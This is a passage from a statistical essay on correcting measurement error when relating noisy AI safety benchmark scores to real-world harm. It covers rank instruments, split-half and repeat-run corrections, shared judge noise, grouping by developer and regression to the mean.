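The outcomes, each multiplied by the number in the second column, sum to −32. The scores, multiplied the same way, sum to 71, so the estimate is −32/71 = −0.45. Ordinary regression on these five models also gives −0.45.

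Using ranks as the instrument keeps most of the information in the scores. It also includes every model, whereas Bartlett's method leaves out the middle third. For normally distributed data, using ranks with 105 models is as precise as regression with 100 or a median split with 157.

Using ranks also reduces the influence of extreme scores. In the running example (true scores with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, noise with standard deviation 5), a model that scores 50 points above the mean has five times as much weight in a regression as one that scores 10 points above it. With ranks, it has only about 1.6 times as much. The extreme score still has some influence because it enters the denominator in full.

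Economists have used this method. In a reply on a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, the Boston College economist Baum (2006) called the rank of the regressor "a common instrument" for errors in variables. He added that the rank is not independent of the regressor, and that it would be a poor instrument if it were. That is correct, but he didn't mention that an instrument must also be unrelated to the score's noise.

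### A strong first stage is no evidence of validity

Researchers who use instruments usually check the "first stage", a regression of the score on the instrument. If the score and the instrument are only weakly related, the final estimate is erratic and its confidence intervals are unreliable. A common rule of thumb is that the first-stage F statistic should be above 10.

Ranks pass this check easily. For normally distributed scores, the correlation between score and rank is about 0.98, and a panel of 40 models would give an F statistic of around 800. But these figures would be the same if the evaluation measured nothing. If every model had the same true score and the observed scores differed only by luck, the ranks would still follow the observed scores just as closely.

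Davidson (1975), in *Errors-in-Variables Estimation Using Extraneous Information*, saw this problem in a wider class of methods, including Wald's and Bartlett's grouping methods. When researchers choose instruments for their correlation with the observed data rather than on theoretical grounds, a stronger correlation makes the instruments more likely to be correlated with the errors too. The rank is an extreme case because it is computed from the score it is supposed to correct.

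In the running example, if ranks are percentiles from 0 to 100, the covariance of rank with score is about 315, of which 252 comes from the true score and 63 from the noise. Only the true-score part is related to the outcome, so the estimate tends to −0.5 × 252/315 = −0.4, the same wrong value that regression gives.

### The limit for any instrument built from the score

The rank, the median split and the outer thirds are all functions of the observed score. Let h(x) be any such function that is correlated with x, and suppose that the score carries no information about u, the other influences on the outcome. Substituting y = α + βθ + u into the instrumental-variable ratio gives

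b → Cov(h, y) / Cov(h, x) = β Cov(h, θ) / Cov(h, x)

The estimate is consistent only if h is uncorrelated with the noise, so that Cov(h, θ) equals Cov(h, x). Noise that raises a model's score can also raise its rank. If the noise is independent of the true score and can change the order of the models, the rank is therefore positively correlated with the noise. The estimate then has the right sign but is too close to zero.

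How far it falls short depends on how the expected true score varies with the observed score. Once x is known, h(x) is fixed, so the numerator can be rewritten:

Cov(h, θ) = Cov(h, E(θ | x))

Suppose the expected true score is a straight line in the observed score, E(θ | x) = μ + λ(x − μ), where μ is the panel mean. Then Cov(h, θ) = λ Cov(h, x), and

b → λβ

whatever function h is. Setting h(x) = x gives ordinary regression, and the other choices give the median split, the outer thirds or the ranks. All of them tend to λβ, and so would any more elaborate weighting of the same scores.

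Normal true scores with normal noise satisfy the straight-line condition, but so do some panels that are far from normal. In the hard safety test described earlier, true pass rates have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If they follow a beta distribution (a standard family of distributions for proportions) and each model answers n independently drawn prompts once, the expected true rate is exactly

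E(θ | x) = (63 × 0.20 + n x) / (63 + n)

This is a straight line in x with slope n/(n + 63), the reliability calculated earlier for that panel. With 100 prompts, the estimate from any instrument built from the pass rates therefore tends to 0.61β, even though the pass rates are skewed and bounded between 0 and 1.

Slopes from −0.4 to −1.0 fit the running example equally well, which is an instance of an older result. According to the economist John Aldrich, in *Reiersøl, Geary and the Idea of Instrumental Variables*, Ragnar Frisch showed in 1934 that the variances and covariance of two noisy variables limit the slope to a range but don't determine its exact value.

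### Panels in which the methods part

If the expected true score is not a linear function of the observed score, the estimates differ, and the rank instrument can give the worst one. Suppose half the models have a true score of 25 and half have 75, and the noise is uniformly distributed between −10 and +10. The weaker models then score between 15 and 35, and the stronger ones between 65 and 85.

Noise never moves a model across the median, so Neyman and Scott's condition holds and the median split tends to β.

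For regression, the variance of the true scores is 25² = 625 and the variance of the noise is 10²/3 = 33.3. The estimate tends to

625 / (625 + 33.3) × β ≈ 0.95β

For the rank instrument, let R be a model's rank as a fraction from 0 to 1. The average of R is 0.25 in the lower cluster and 0.75 in the upper one. Each cluster is therefore 0.25 from the middle rank and 25 points from the middle score, which gives

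Cov(R, θ) = 0.25 × 25 = 6.25

Within a cluster, all the models have the same true score, and their order depends only on luck. As the noise rises from −10 to +10, R rises by 0.5, or by 1/40 per point of noise. Hence

Cov(R, e) = 33.3/40 = 0.83

and the estimate tends to

6.25 / (6.25 + 0.83) × β ≈ 0.88β

The rank instrument does worse than regression here because ranking spaces the models evenly. The gap in scores from 35 to 65 shrinks to a single step between neighbouring ranks, while the small random differences within each cluster spread over half the ranking. Noise makes up about 5% of the variance of the scores but 25% of the variance of the ranks.

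The difference also shows in the slopes between models with neighbouring scores. Yitzhaki and Schechtman show in *The Gini Instrumental Variable, or the "double instrumental variable" estimator* that ordinary regression and Gini regression both give weighted averages of these slopes. Gini regression is a method from research on inequality, and its slope is the same ratio as Durbin's. Instrumental-variable estimates are weighted sums of the same slopes.

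In the two-cluster panel, scores within a cluster differ only by luck, so the expected slope there is zero. Between the clusters, the expected outcome changes by 50β over an empty stretch of 30 points, a slope of about 1.67β. The median split gives this stretch 60% of the weight, and 0.6 × (50/30)β = β. Regression gives it 57% and ranks give it 53%. When the expected true score is linear in the observed score, the expected slope is λβ everywhere, so the weights make no difference.

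The next table compares the methods on this panel and on those from the previous section, with β = −0.5. It adds a panel in which the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points for 95% of the models and 20.6 points for the other 5%, whose runs went badly wrong. A bug in the program that extracts the models' answers could cause such errors.

| Panel | λ | Regression | Median split | Rank instrument |
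|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, normal noise | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Clusters at 25 and 75 | 0.95 | −0.47 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Clusters at 40 and 60 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| One central bunch and a few outliers | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Normal scores, occasional gross errors | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.43 |

Ranks beat regression in the last panel because most of its extreme scores are errors, and ranking reduces their weight. In the panel with a central bunch, the extreme scores belong to models that really differ, so reducing their weight discards the best information. A researcher has to know which kind of extreme score a panel contains before choosing ranks over regression, and a single run of the evaluation is not enough to tell.

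### When ranks give a consistent estimate

Ranks are a legitimate instrument if the researcher knows the order of the true scores from a source other than the noisy scores. *The Fitting of Straight Lines When Both Variables Are Subject to Error* (1972, not Wald's paper of almost the same title) proposes two ways to fit a line when the order of the true means is known, one of them based on grouping, and gives criteria for choosing between them.

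Something close to this can happen with AI models. Suppose a developer saves copies of a model at ten stages of refusal training, and each stage makes the model more resistant to attack. The developer then knows the order of the copies' true scores before running any evaluation, so the ranks are free of the evaluation's noise. But an instrument must also be unrelated to u, and the effect of resistance on the outcome is still hard to separate from the effects of other changes during training. For example, longer training might make a model less willing to answer any question, which would reduce harmful answers without changing its resistance to attack.

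The other possibility is that the noise never changes the order. If 11 models have true scores of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the noise is always less than 5 points either way, their observed order is always correct, so their ranks are unrelated to the noise. Adding models eventually breaks this, because their true scores must fit closer together between 0 and 100. With 101 models, the average distance between neighbouring true scores is at most one point, and noise of a few points will reorder many of them. For noise to have no effect, a full ranking needs a wide enough gap between every pair of neighbouring true scores, while a median split needs only one such gap.

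Models with equal true scores cause the same problem, however far they are from the rest. If a researcher gave every model in a cluster the same rank, the panel with true scores of 25 and 75 would again give −0.5, but the ranks would only label two groups. Gillard thinks the ranks of observed data are unlikely to match those of the true values, and calls Durbin's estimator inconsistent for that reason.

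When reliability is very high, the remaining error may be too small to matter. But if the data are normally distributed, ordinary regression then has the same small error and is slightly more precise.

### Why the Durbin-Wu-Hausman test can miss the problem

Durbin's 1954 paper also contains an early version of what is now called the Hausman test, which economists use to decide whether they need an instrument. Dhrymes reports that Durbin introduced the test explicitly. De-Min Wu extended it in 1973, and Jerry Hausman gave it a broader rationale in 1978. A textbook study guide from Oxford University Press presents the test as a way to find out whether measurement errors are serious enough to justify using instruments instead of ordinary regression.

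The test compares an estimate that is precise but possibly biased with one that is less precise but consistent. With one score and one instrument, the statistic is

H = (b_IV − b_OLS)² / (Var(b_IV) − Var(b_OLS))

where b_IV is the instrumental-variable estimate and b_OLS is the regression estimate. If regression is consistent too, the two estimates should differ only by chance, and H exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in a large panel. A larger value is evidence that regression is biased. This reasoning depends on b_IV being consistent.

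With the rank as the instrument, both estimates in the running example tend to −0.4. In a panel of 400 models, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.005, so the test could detect a gap of one or two hundredths. Because the two estimates tend to the same value, the test rejects regression in only 5% of panels, the same rate as for an evaluation with no noise. A larger panel or a noisier evaluation doesn't change this rate. A researcher might therefore conclude that measurement error is harmless even though it has removed a fifth of the effect.

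If the instrument were a second score with independent noise, the instrumental-variable estimate would converge to −0.5. The test would then reject regression almost every time with 400 models, but only about 40% of the time with 40 models. With a small panel, the test can therefore easily miss a bias of this size even when the instrument is valid.

A significant difference between the regression and rank estimates can also mislead. In the panel with clusters at 25 and 75, the regression estimate tends to −0.47 and the rank-instrument estimate to −0.44. If the panel is large enough, the test rejects regression. An analyst would then usually report the instrumental-variable estimate, which is further than the regression estimate from the true value of −0.5.

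Tests of the instruments do not close the gap either. When one instrument corrects one score, the residuals are uncorrelated with the instrument by construction, so the data provide no evidence about whether it is valid. A researcher with several instruments can check whether they give the same estimate, but Dhrymes shows that the data can never test the validity of all of them at once. Adding the median split and the outer thirds to the rank would allow such a check. For normal data, all three estimates converge on −0.4, so the instruments would usually pass.

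A second noisy score provides additional instruments. *OLS Estimation when Two Noisy Measures of a Regressor are Available* (Snell, 2025) uses each score, and functions of it, as instruments for the other, and tests whether the resulting restrictions hold.

### Other methods that use ranks

Some estimators with "rank" in their name do not take their instrument from the noisy score, and the argument against Durbin's method does not apply to them. *Robust Estimation with Nonrandom Measurement Error and Weak Instruments* (Betz, 2013) addresses two problems with standard instrumental-variable estimates, measurement error that is not random and an instrument that is only weakly related to the explanatory variable. Betz's estimator uses randomization inference, which bases its conclusions on how chance assigned the instrument. In Monte Carlo studies, which apply a method to many simulated data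 sets, it was less biased and more efficient than the standard estimate.

Rank estimators of this type generally work as follows:

1. Choose a candidate value for the effect, β₀.
2. Subtract β₀x from each outcome.
3. Rank the adjusted outcomes.
4. Check whether these ranks are related to the instrument.
5. Repeat with other candidate values, and keep those for which there is no clear relationship.

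Using ranks makes the test less sensitive to extreme values, but the instrument provides the information that separates signal from noise. For AI models, the instrument might be a random draw that sets how much refusal training each model gets. A researcher with only one noisy score and no outside instrument can't use the method.

*On a consistent rank estimate in a linear structural model* describes a consistent rank method that uses no outside instrument. For each candidate slope, the method transforms the data so that the resulting variables are uncorrelated if that slope is the true one. The estimate is the slope at which the Kendall rank correlation between these variables is zero.

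If ordinary covariance replaces Kendall's measure, the same procedure gives total least squares, which requires knowing the ratio of the two variables' noise variances. In the running example, e and u both have a variance of 25, so the ratio is one and total least squares gives −0.5. If the variance of u were 50 and a researcher still assumed a ratio of one, the estimate would be −0.62. For AI outcomes, the ratio is hard to know because u includes every other influence on harm as well as measurement error.

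Rank correlations, such as Spearman's, measure how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the outcomes. They have no units, so they don't measure how much harm would fall for each point of safety score. Noise in the scores also weakens them by changing the order of the models. If the data in the running example are normal, Spearman's correlation with the outcome is −0.69 for the true score and −0.61 for the observed score. A study that reports only rank correlations is therefore still affected by measurement error.

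### Higher moments: a route that needs non-normal scores

The third-moment methods mentioned earlier belong to a wider family that uses higher moments (averages of products of three or more variables) and works only when the true scores are not normally distributed. Erickson and Whited (2002), in *Two-Step GMM Estimation of the Errors-in-Variables Model Using High-Order Moments*, trace the idea to a 1937 conjecture by Neyman. Olav Reiersøl produced the first estimator in 1941, and Roy Geary gave the first comprehensive treatment in 1942.

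The simplest version measures x and y from their means and assumes that the true score, the noise and u are all independent. Expanding the products gives

E(x²y) = β E(θ³)
E(xy²) = β² E(θ³)

where θ is also measured from its mean. Dividing the second line by the first gives β. The ratio exists only if β is not zero and the true scores are skewed, which makes E(θ³) different from zero. If the true scores in the running example had a skewness of 0.5, the two averages would be −250 and 125, and their ratio would be −0.5. With normal true scores, both averages are zero and the ratio is undefined. Erickson and Whited point out that a researcher can test for this by checking whether both sample averages are close to zero.

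Geary's ratio is also an instrumental-variable estimate, with the product xy as its instrument, so its instrument depends on the outcome as well as the score. The squared deviation of the score, x², depends only on the score, and it also gives a consistent estimate if the true scores are skewed and the noise is symmetric and independent of them. Rank fails as an instrument because a lucky run tends to raise a model's rank whether its score is high or low. A lucky run raises the squared deviation of a high-scoring model but lowers that of a low-scoring one, and these effects cancel when the noise is symmetric.

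With 40 models and a skewness of 0.5, the sample average of x²y would have a standard error of roughly 265, slightly more than the value of 250 it is meant to detect, so the estimate would often have the wrong sign or be far too large. *Higher Moment Estimators for Linear Regression Models With Errors in the Variables* notes that most earlier estimators of this kind, including one by Durbin, seem to be "quite erratic", and proposes other instruments based on higher moments. Erickson and Whited combine many moment equations to gain precision, and their estimators performed well in simulations.

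Pass rates also violate the assumption that noise is independent of the true score, because on a hard safety test the noise variance is larger for models with higher true rates. In the example with a mean pass rate of 0.20 and 100 prompts, this dependence increases E(x²y) by about a third, so Geary's ratio tends to 0.76β. That is closer to β than the 0.61β from regression or ranks, but a larger panel will not remove the remaining error.

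## Groups formed from independent information: repeat runs, split tests and outside attributes

Grouping models by a noisy score understates the effect because the luck that puts a model in the upper group also raises that group's mean score. To keep the same luck from affecting both, researchers can form the groups from one measurement and calculate the mean scores from another. The two measurements can be repeat runs of the evaluation or two halves of the same test. Researchers can also group models by an attribute from outside the evaluation, such as each model's developer.

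### Grouping on one run and scoring on another

Suppose a researcher in the running example, where β is −0.5 and λ is 0.8, evaluates every model twice, splits the panel at the median score from the first run and compares the two halves.

| | Lower half | Upper half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, first run | 41.1 | 58.9 | 17.8 |
| Mean score, second run | 42.9 | 57.1 | 14.3 |
| Mean outcome, relative to the whole panel | +3.6 | −3.6 | −7.1 |

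On the second run, both halves score closer to the average, which is regression to the mean. The noise in that run is independent of how the researcher formed the groups, so it averages out and the gap in scores falls to the true gap of 14.3. Dividing −7.1 by 14.3 gives −0.5. About 15% of the models are still in the wrong half, but they now shrink the gaps in scores and outcomes by the same proportion.

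The same algebra covers ranks, outer thirds and any other function h of the first score x₁. With x₂ as the second score,

Cov(h(x₁), y) / Cov(h(x₁), x₂) = β Cov(h, θ) / Cov(h, θ) = β

This requires the first run's noise to be unrelated to the second run's noise and to u, but the data need not be normal. In the panel with a central bunch and a few outliers, a median split on a single score tended to −0.28, while a split on the first run with scores from the second tends to −0.5.

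Finance has used this method for half a century. In 1973, Eugene Fama and James MacBeth tested whether riskier shares earn higher returns, but they had only noisy estimates of each share's risk. They ranked shares by estimated risk in one period, grouped them into portfolios by rank, and estimated the portfolios' risk again with data from the next period.

The order of the periods matters if true scores change, as they can when a developer updates a model between runs. Grouping on the earlier run is safe if the scores come from the same period as the outcomes, because both gaps then reflect the later true scores. Grouping on the later run and scoring on the earlier one is not safe, and gives −0.56 if true scores at the two dates have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9.

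### Splitting one test into halves

A researcher who can't repeat the evaluation can divide its items instead. For a panel of models, the procedure is:

1. Divide the items at random into halves A and B, with the same division for every model. Keep related items together, such as rewordings of one attack.
2. Group the models by their scores on half A, or use those scores as the instrument.
3. Divide the gap in outcomes by the gap in half-B scores.
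4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for many random divisions and take the median.
6. For the standard error, resample whole models with replacement and redo the calculation each time.

The outcomes must come from data outside the test, because otherwise their noise would be correlated with the noise in the halves. Steps 4 to 6 follow *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, which takes the median because a few divisions with a low correlation between the halves can give extreme estimates. The spread of the estimates across divisions can't replace the standard error in step 6, because all the divisions use the same models and the spread therefore leaves out the uncertainty from having only a few dozen models.

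Halving a test doubles the noise variance. In the running example it rises from 25 to 50, so each half has a reliability of 100/150 = 0.67, compared with 0.8 for the whole test. A median split on half A puts about 20% of the models in the wrong group, and the true gap between the groups shrinks to 13.0. The gap in outcomes shrinks to −6.5, and the estimate is still −0.5.

If the half scores themselves serve as instruments, the average of the two swapped estimates has a simple form:

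b = Cov(whole-test score, y) / Cov(half-A score, half-B score)

This equals the ordinary regression slope divided by an estimate of the whole test's reliability, so splitting the test estimates λ and applies the standard correction, −0.4/0.8, in a single step. Dividing the whole-test slope by the correlation between the halves, 0.67, would wrongly give −0.6, because that correlation is the reliability of a test half as long.

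The correction makes the estimate less precise, and with a small panel this loss can outweigh the benefit. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, point out that instrumental-variable estimates are consistent but still biased in finite samples, and they say in the subtitle that ignoring measurement error is OK "sometimes". The next table gives the typical error in the running example, calculated from large-sample formulas with a standard deviation of 5 for u.

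| Models | One run: regression | One run: swapped halves | Two runs: regression on the average | Two runs: swapped runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With one run, swapped halves do better than regression once there are about 20 models. With two runs, the instrument does better than regression on the average of the runs once there are about 26. A team with 13 models and the budget for a second run would therefore do slightly better to average the runs and accept some attenuation.

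These formulas assume that the two halves are clearly correlated, but on hard tests they may not be. In the hard safety test described earlier, with 100 prompts, each half has a reliability of 50/(50 + 63) = 0.44. With 40 models, the first-stage F statistic would be around 9, just under the usual threshold of 10. If the true pass rates had a standard deviation of two percentage points instead of five, each half would have a reliability of 0.11, and the halves would correlate negatively in about a quarter of 40-model panels. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* recommends flagging or discarding such divisions. If many divisions have this problem, the panel contains too little information about the true scores, and keeping only the other divisions does not add any.

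### How much the estimates change in practice

Social scientists have applied the idea to surveys, official statistics and text. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) presents techniques developed for the Caltech Cohort Study, which repeatedly surveys the university's students and pays them according to their answers. The method uses duplicate measures of a trait as instruments for each other and combines the results. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv replicated three classic experiments, and the results changed substantially once they allowed for measurement error. They warn that ignoring it may lead a field to mistake existing phenomena for new ones.

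Snell split the counties of each US state alphabetically into two groups with roughly equal populations and calculated an unemployment rate for each group. Ordinary regressions of the yearly change in log burglaries on the change in each rate gave slopes of 0.50 and 0.36, neither clearly different from zero. Using the two rates as instruments for each other raised the slope to 1.07. This increase implies a reliability of about 0.4 for each rate, but the standard error was 0.41, so the data are compatible with a much smaller correction.

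*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) applies the approach to scores that language models and other prediction methods assign to documents. It randomly divides the documents into two sets, matches each document in the first set to the most similar one in the second, and uses the matched document's score as the instrument. In one application, it reanalyses a study of more than 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments, in which speeches on topics more typical of women received less applause. The reanalysis changed the coefficient from −0.100 to −0.138.

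Their second application concerns Chinese firms and spending on poverty relief. The coefficient on political risk after 2015 rose from 0.016 to 0.021, while its standard error more than doubled, from 0.003 to 0.007. Canen and Enamorado did not have the original texts, so they matched firms on topic scores that came from the same classified conversations as the risk score. Firms matched this way tend to have similar noise as well as similar true risk, which pulls the estimate back towards the ordinary regression estimate.

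The true coefficient in the simulations was −2. At the lowest noise level, with 5,000 documents, the estimate using the instrument had a typical error of 0.25, compared with 0.18 for ordinary regression. With 50,000 documents, the errors were 0.09 and 0.17. A panel of a few dozen AI models has no close neighbours to match, so the second score has to come from the same model.

### Standardised scores and the correction that overshoots

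Many studies report effects per standard deviation of a score instead of per point. Political scientists do this with traits such as ideology or political knowledge, which have no natural unit, and AI researchers do it when they combine benchmarks into a safety or capability index. The usual instrumental-variable estimate is then too large.

In the running example, one standard deviation of true score is 10 points, so the effect per standard deviation is −5. The standard deviation of observed scores is √125 = 11.2 points because it includes the noise, so standardising the observed scores makes each unit 11.2 points. Using the instrument gives the correct slope of −0.5 per point, which becomes 11.2 × (−0.5) = −5.6 per standardised unit. Ordinary regression gives a slope of −0.4 per point, which becomes 11.2 × (−0.4) = −4.5. The two estimates miss the true value of −5 by similar amounts in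 opposite directions.

In general, ordinary regression on a standardised score tends to √λ times the true effect, and the instrumental estimate tends to the true effect divided by √λ. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* derives both results and corrects the instrumental estimate by multiplying it by the square root of the correlation between the two measures. In this example, the corrected estimate is −5.6 × √0.8 ≈ −5. When the measures are half tests, the correction uses the correlation between the halves and assumes they are equally noisy. If they are not, averaging the two estimates obtained by swapping the halves' roles removes most of the error.

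The size of the overshoot depends on how short the test is. The main example uses a US survey of 3,059 people, in which four factual questions measure political knowledge and a seven-point scale measures whether people see voting as a duty.

| Method | Estimated effect per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all four questions | 0.42 |
| Split halves as instruments, uncorrected | 1.14 |
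| Split halves with the square-root correction | 0.62 |
| Joint statistical model of the answers and the outcome | 0.67 |

The last row is the benchmark, so the uncorrected instrument did worse than ignoring the noise. Judging from the figures, the two-question halves correlated at only about 0.3. The problem shrinks with more questions. In simulations based on a 30-item survey of political opinions, the corrected estimates exceeded the ordinary regression estimates by about 35% with six items and about 20% with 12. The confidence intervals still contained the true value too rarely when there were few items.

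A researcher who keeps scores in their original unit, such as percentage points of attacks resisted, doesn't need the square-root step. The error comes from applying a correction meant for points to a scale in standard deviations.

### Noise that two measurements share

Everything so far assumes that the two scores have unrelated noise. If they share some of it, the instrument treats the shared part as true score, and

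b → β Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + shared noise variance)

Suppose 10 of the 25 units of noise variance in the running example come from a judge model that consistently over-rates some models' style and under-rates others'. The covariance between the two scores is then 110 instead of 100, so the estimate tends to −50/110 ≈ −0.45, and the correction removes about half of the bias. If all the noise were shared, the correction would remove none of the bias, and the estimate would tend to −0.4.

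A longer test does not remove the judge's error. At Anand's lower reliability ceiling for MT-Bench (0.6), two very long halves of the test marked by the same judge would correlate almost perfectly, so the split-half correction would leave the estimate at −0.30. If two judges with unrelated errors each marked one half, the halves would correlate at 0.6 and the estimate would return to −0.5.

A second judge is a safer choice if it comes from a different company than the first. Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, had language models rate how much AI could help with occupational tasks. On 114 tasks that three models rated, the ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 correlated at 0.77. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at 0.41 with Haiku's and 0.31 with Sonnet's. In a wage equation for 53,837 people, using Sonnet's ratings as an instrument for Haiku's raised the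 coefficient from 0.080 to 0.100.

Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments because they agree more. But agreement can come from shared errors as well as from accuracy. If all three models had independent noise, Haiku's reliability would be 0.77 × 0.41/0.31 = 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1. Chance could explain the excess in a sample of 114 tasks, but shared noise between the two Claude models would produce the same pattern. If they do share noise, it still biases the 0.100 estimate downward. Espinal Maya also recommends standardising the ratings first, which would push the estimate in the opposite direction.

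Canen and Enamorado simulated a more severe case, in which the same mistake in the scoring program's weights affected every document. At medium noise with 20,000 documents, the typical error was 0.92 with the instrument and 1.01 with ordinary regression. When the noise was independent, the errors were 0.17 and 0.68.

Several features of AI evaluations produce shared noise:

- **Prompt wording.** A template may happen to suit some models. If both runs use it, both scores include the advantage.
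- **Contaminated items.** A model that saw some test items in training gets a higher score on both halves, because a random division spreads those items evenly.
- **The same questions.** A second run on the same questions repeats any luck in which questions the test contains.

The last of these depends on what the researcher means by the true score. In Miller's example with uniformly distributed difficulty, a third of the noise comes from the choice of questions. If that part of the noise differs from model to model, two runs on the same questions share 8.3 of the 25 units of noise, and the estimate is −0.46. Splitting the items avoids this overlap because each half has its own questions. But for a researcher interested only in the test's fixed questions, repeat runs are the right choice, and split halves would overshoot by about 8%.

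Changing more than one thing between the two runs can remove some of the noise they share. For example, the first run could use older items, and the second could use items written after the models' training cutoff, a different prompt template and a judge from a different company. If the two judges use different scales, the scales need to be aligned before swapping the runs and averaging the slopes, because the slopes would otherwise be in different units.

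### Testing whether the noise is independent

Snell shows that shared noise can't be detected by using each score as an instrument for the other and checking whether the two estimates agree. In the example with 10 shared units, both estimates tend to −50/110, so they agree even though both are wrong.

Snell proposes three tests instead:

1. Regress the difference between the two scores on the outcome. If the noise is unrelated to true scores and to other causes, the slope should be zero.
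2. Use the first score, its cube and (where available) its value in the previous period as instruments for the second score, and test whether they give the same estimate.
3. Do the same with the scores swapped.

Subtracting one score from the other removes any noise they share, so the first test can't detect it. Detecting it depends on the cubes and earlier values. With jointly normal data, the cube of a score gives the same limit as the score itself, −0.45 in the example, so it can't detect shared noise either. Snell's simulations use strongly skewed data, which makes cubes more informative.

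Even so, the tests had little power in small samples. In four scenarios, both scores shared every problem with the noise, and the resulting bias was between 12% and 39%. With 50 observations, at least one test rejected in only 9% to 33% of simulations, compared with 9% when nothing was wrong. The rate was 17% in the scenario with 39% bias. With 1,000 observations, the tests detected the problem in 79% to 100% of simulations. They did much better in small samples when at least part of the problem affected the two scores differently. In those scenarios, they rejected in at least 57% of simulations with 50 observations. Passing all three tests with a panel of 40 models is therefore almost no evidence that a shared judge is harmless.

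Measuring the shared noise directly is more promising. Two judges can each mark both runs, and the researcher can subtract one judge's score from the other's for each model in each run. If the judges' errors toward particular models persist, the gaps from the first run will resemble the gaps from the second. When the judges' errors are unrelated to each other, the covariance between the two sets of gaps is the sum of the two judges' persistent noise variances. If each variance is 10, the covariance is 20, with a standard error of about 4.5 in a panel of 40 models. This works in a small panel because the true scores and the randomness in the answers cancel when both judges mark the same responses. The method can't detect errors that both judges share.

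### Groups set by developer, family or size

Grouping models by outside attributes requires no second measurement, because a model's developer, family and size do not depend on the noise in its test score. Akritas proposed a method for error-free variables in which both the number of groups and the number of observations in each can grow with the sample.

*Instrumental variables vs. grouping approach for reducing bias due to measurement error* (Batistatou and McNamee, 2008) studies predefined groups in epidemiology. It shows that the usual method, which regresses each group's mean outcome on its mean exposure, gives the same estimate as an instrumental-variable analysis with the group mean as the instrument. Some bias remains because each group's mean includes its own members' noise. The amount of bias depends on the size of the groups, the reliability of the measurements and the contrast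 between groups.

For the running example, suppose the panel has many developers with equal numbers of models. If contrast is the share of true-score variance that lies between developers, the estimate tends to these values:

| Models per developer | Contrast 0 | Contrast 0.4 | Contrast 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.44 |
| 5 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.47 |
| 20 | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

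With no contrast between groups, the groups are random and averaging reduces true differences and noise equally, so grouping does not help. Batistatou and McNamee also tried using the ranks of the group means as the instrument and found little improvement. When each person has two independent measurements, they propose combining grouping with the second measurement. This method is less sensitive to low reliability than using the second measurement alone as the instrument.

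We can solve the own-noise problem directly by using the mean score of the *other* models from the same developer as each model's instrument. This is called jackknife instrumental-variable estimation. Devereux (2007), in *Improved Errors-in-Variables Estimators for Grouped Data*, proves that it is identical to the standard errors-in-variables estimator for grouped data, which subtracts an estimate of the noise. This estimator is still biased in finite samples, and Devereux derives an alternative that is not. When he applied the methods to men's labour supply in US Census data, the estimates differed considerably even though the sample was quite large.

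For AI panels, the larger difficulty is imprecision. In the running example, with 40 models from eight developers and a contrast of 0.4, the jackknife's standard error would be roughly 0.17. Ordinary regression's typical error, including bias, is 0.13.

A more serious problem is that developers affect outcomes in ways other than through the score. In the earlier example, monitoring by large safety teams made the covariance between θ and u −20. Suppose all of that covariance is between developers, and that the contrast is 0.4, so 40 of the 100 units of true-score variance are between developers too. Grouping by developer then gives

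(−0.5 × 40 − 20) / 40 = −1.0

which is twice the true effect. Ordinary regression on the noisy scores gives −0.56 in the same panel. Grouping by developer removes the noise, but it also discards the comparisons between models from the same developer, which are the ones that monitoring does not distort. Model size has a similar weakness. Larger models may produce more or less harm because they are more capable, whatever their safety score.

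The developer is more useful as a control. If a researcher compares models only with others from the same developer, differences in monitoring between developers do not affect the estimate. Noise then biases the slope more, because only 60 units of true variance remain with the same 25 units of noise. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* gives the attenuation factor, which here is 60/(60 + 25) = 0.71, so the slope within developers tends to −0.35. Using a second run as the instrument for the first, again within developers, brings it back to −0.5. This combination needs several models per developer and a larger panel, and it still fails if the safety practices that affect harm differ between models from the same developer.

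## Experiments: interventions tested on models grouped by their baseline score

In an experiment, researchers decide which models receive an intervention, so a developer's other safety measures need not distort the comparison. Noise in the baseline score (the score before the intervention) can still distort it if researchers use that score to choose which models to treat or to judge which models benefit most. In the design with the least protection against this distortion, researchers test the models once before the intervention and once after, with no untreated models for comparison.

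### Improvement with no intervention at all

In the running example, a higher score means a safer model. Suppose a team tests a large panel of models, then retests the lowest-scoring tenth without changing them. The average score of those models rises from 30.4 to 34.3. If the team also retests the top tenth, that group's average falls from 69.6 to 65.7.

This is regression to the mean. With normally distributed data and a reliability λ of 0.8, each group's average moves a fifth of the way back toward the panel's mean on the second run. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says the effect occurs whenever two paired measurements are not perfectly correlated. On the hard safety test with 100 prompts, where λ is 0.61, the lowest-scoring tenth of models would resist about 10% of attacks in the first run and about 14% in the second. A team that added a safety prompt with no effect between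 the runs could report a 40% relative improvement for this group.

The whole panel's average does not move, because good and bad luck cancel out. The apparent improvement comes from selecting models by their first score. Athabasca University's *Regression to the Mean*, a page of teaching material, illustrates this with two versions of an invented study. Children take a test of self-protection skills, watch an interactive video and retake the test, but the experimenter can retest only ten of them. In one version she retests the ten worst performers, and their average rises from 0.1 to 2.5. In the other she picks ten children at random, and their average rises from 1.1 to 2.5. The second result is better evidence for the video, although practice on the first test could also have raised the scores.

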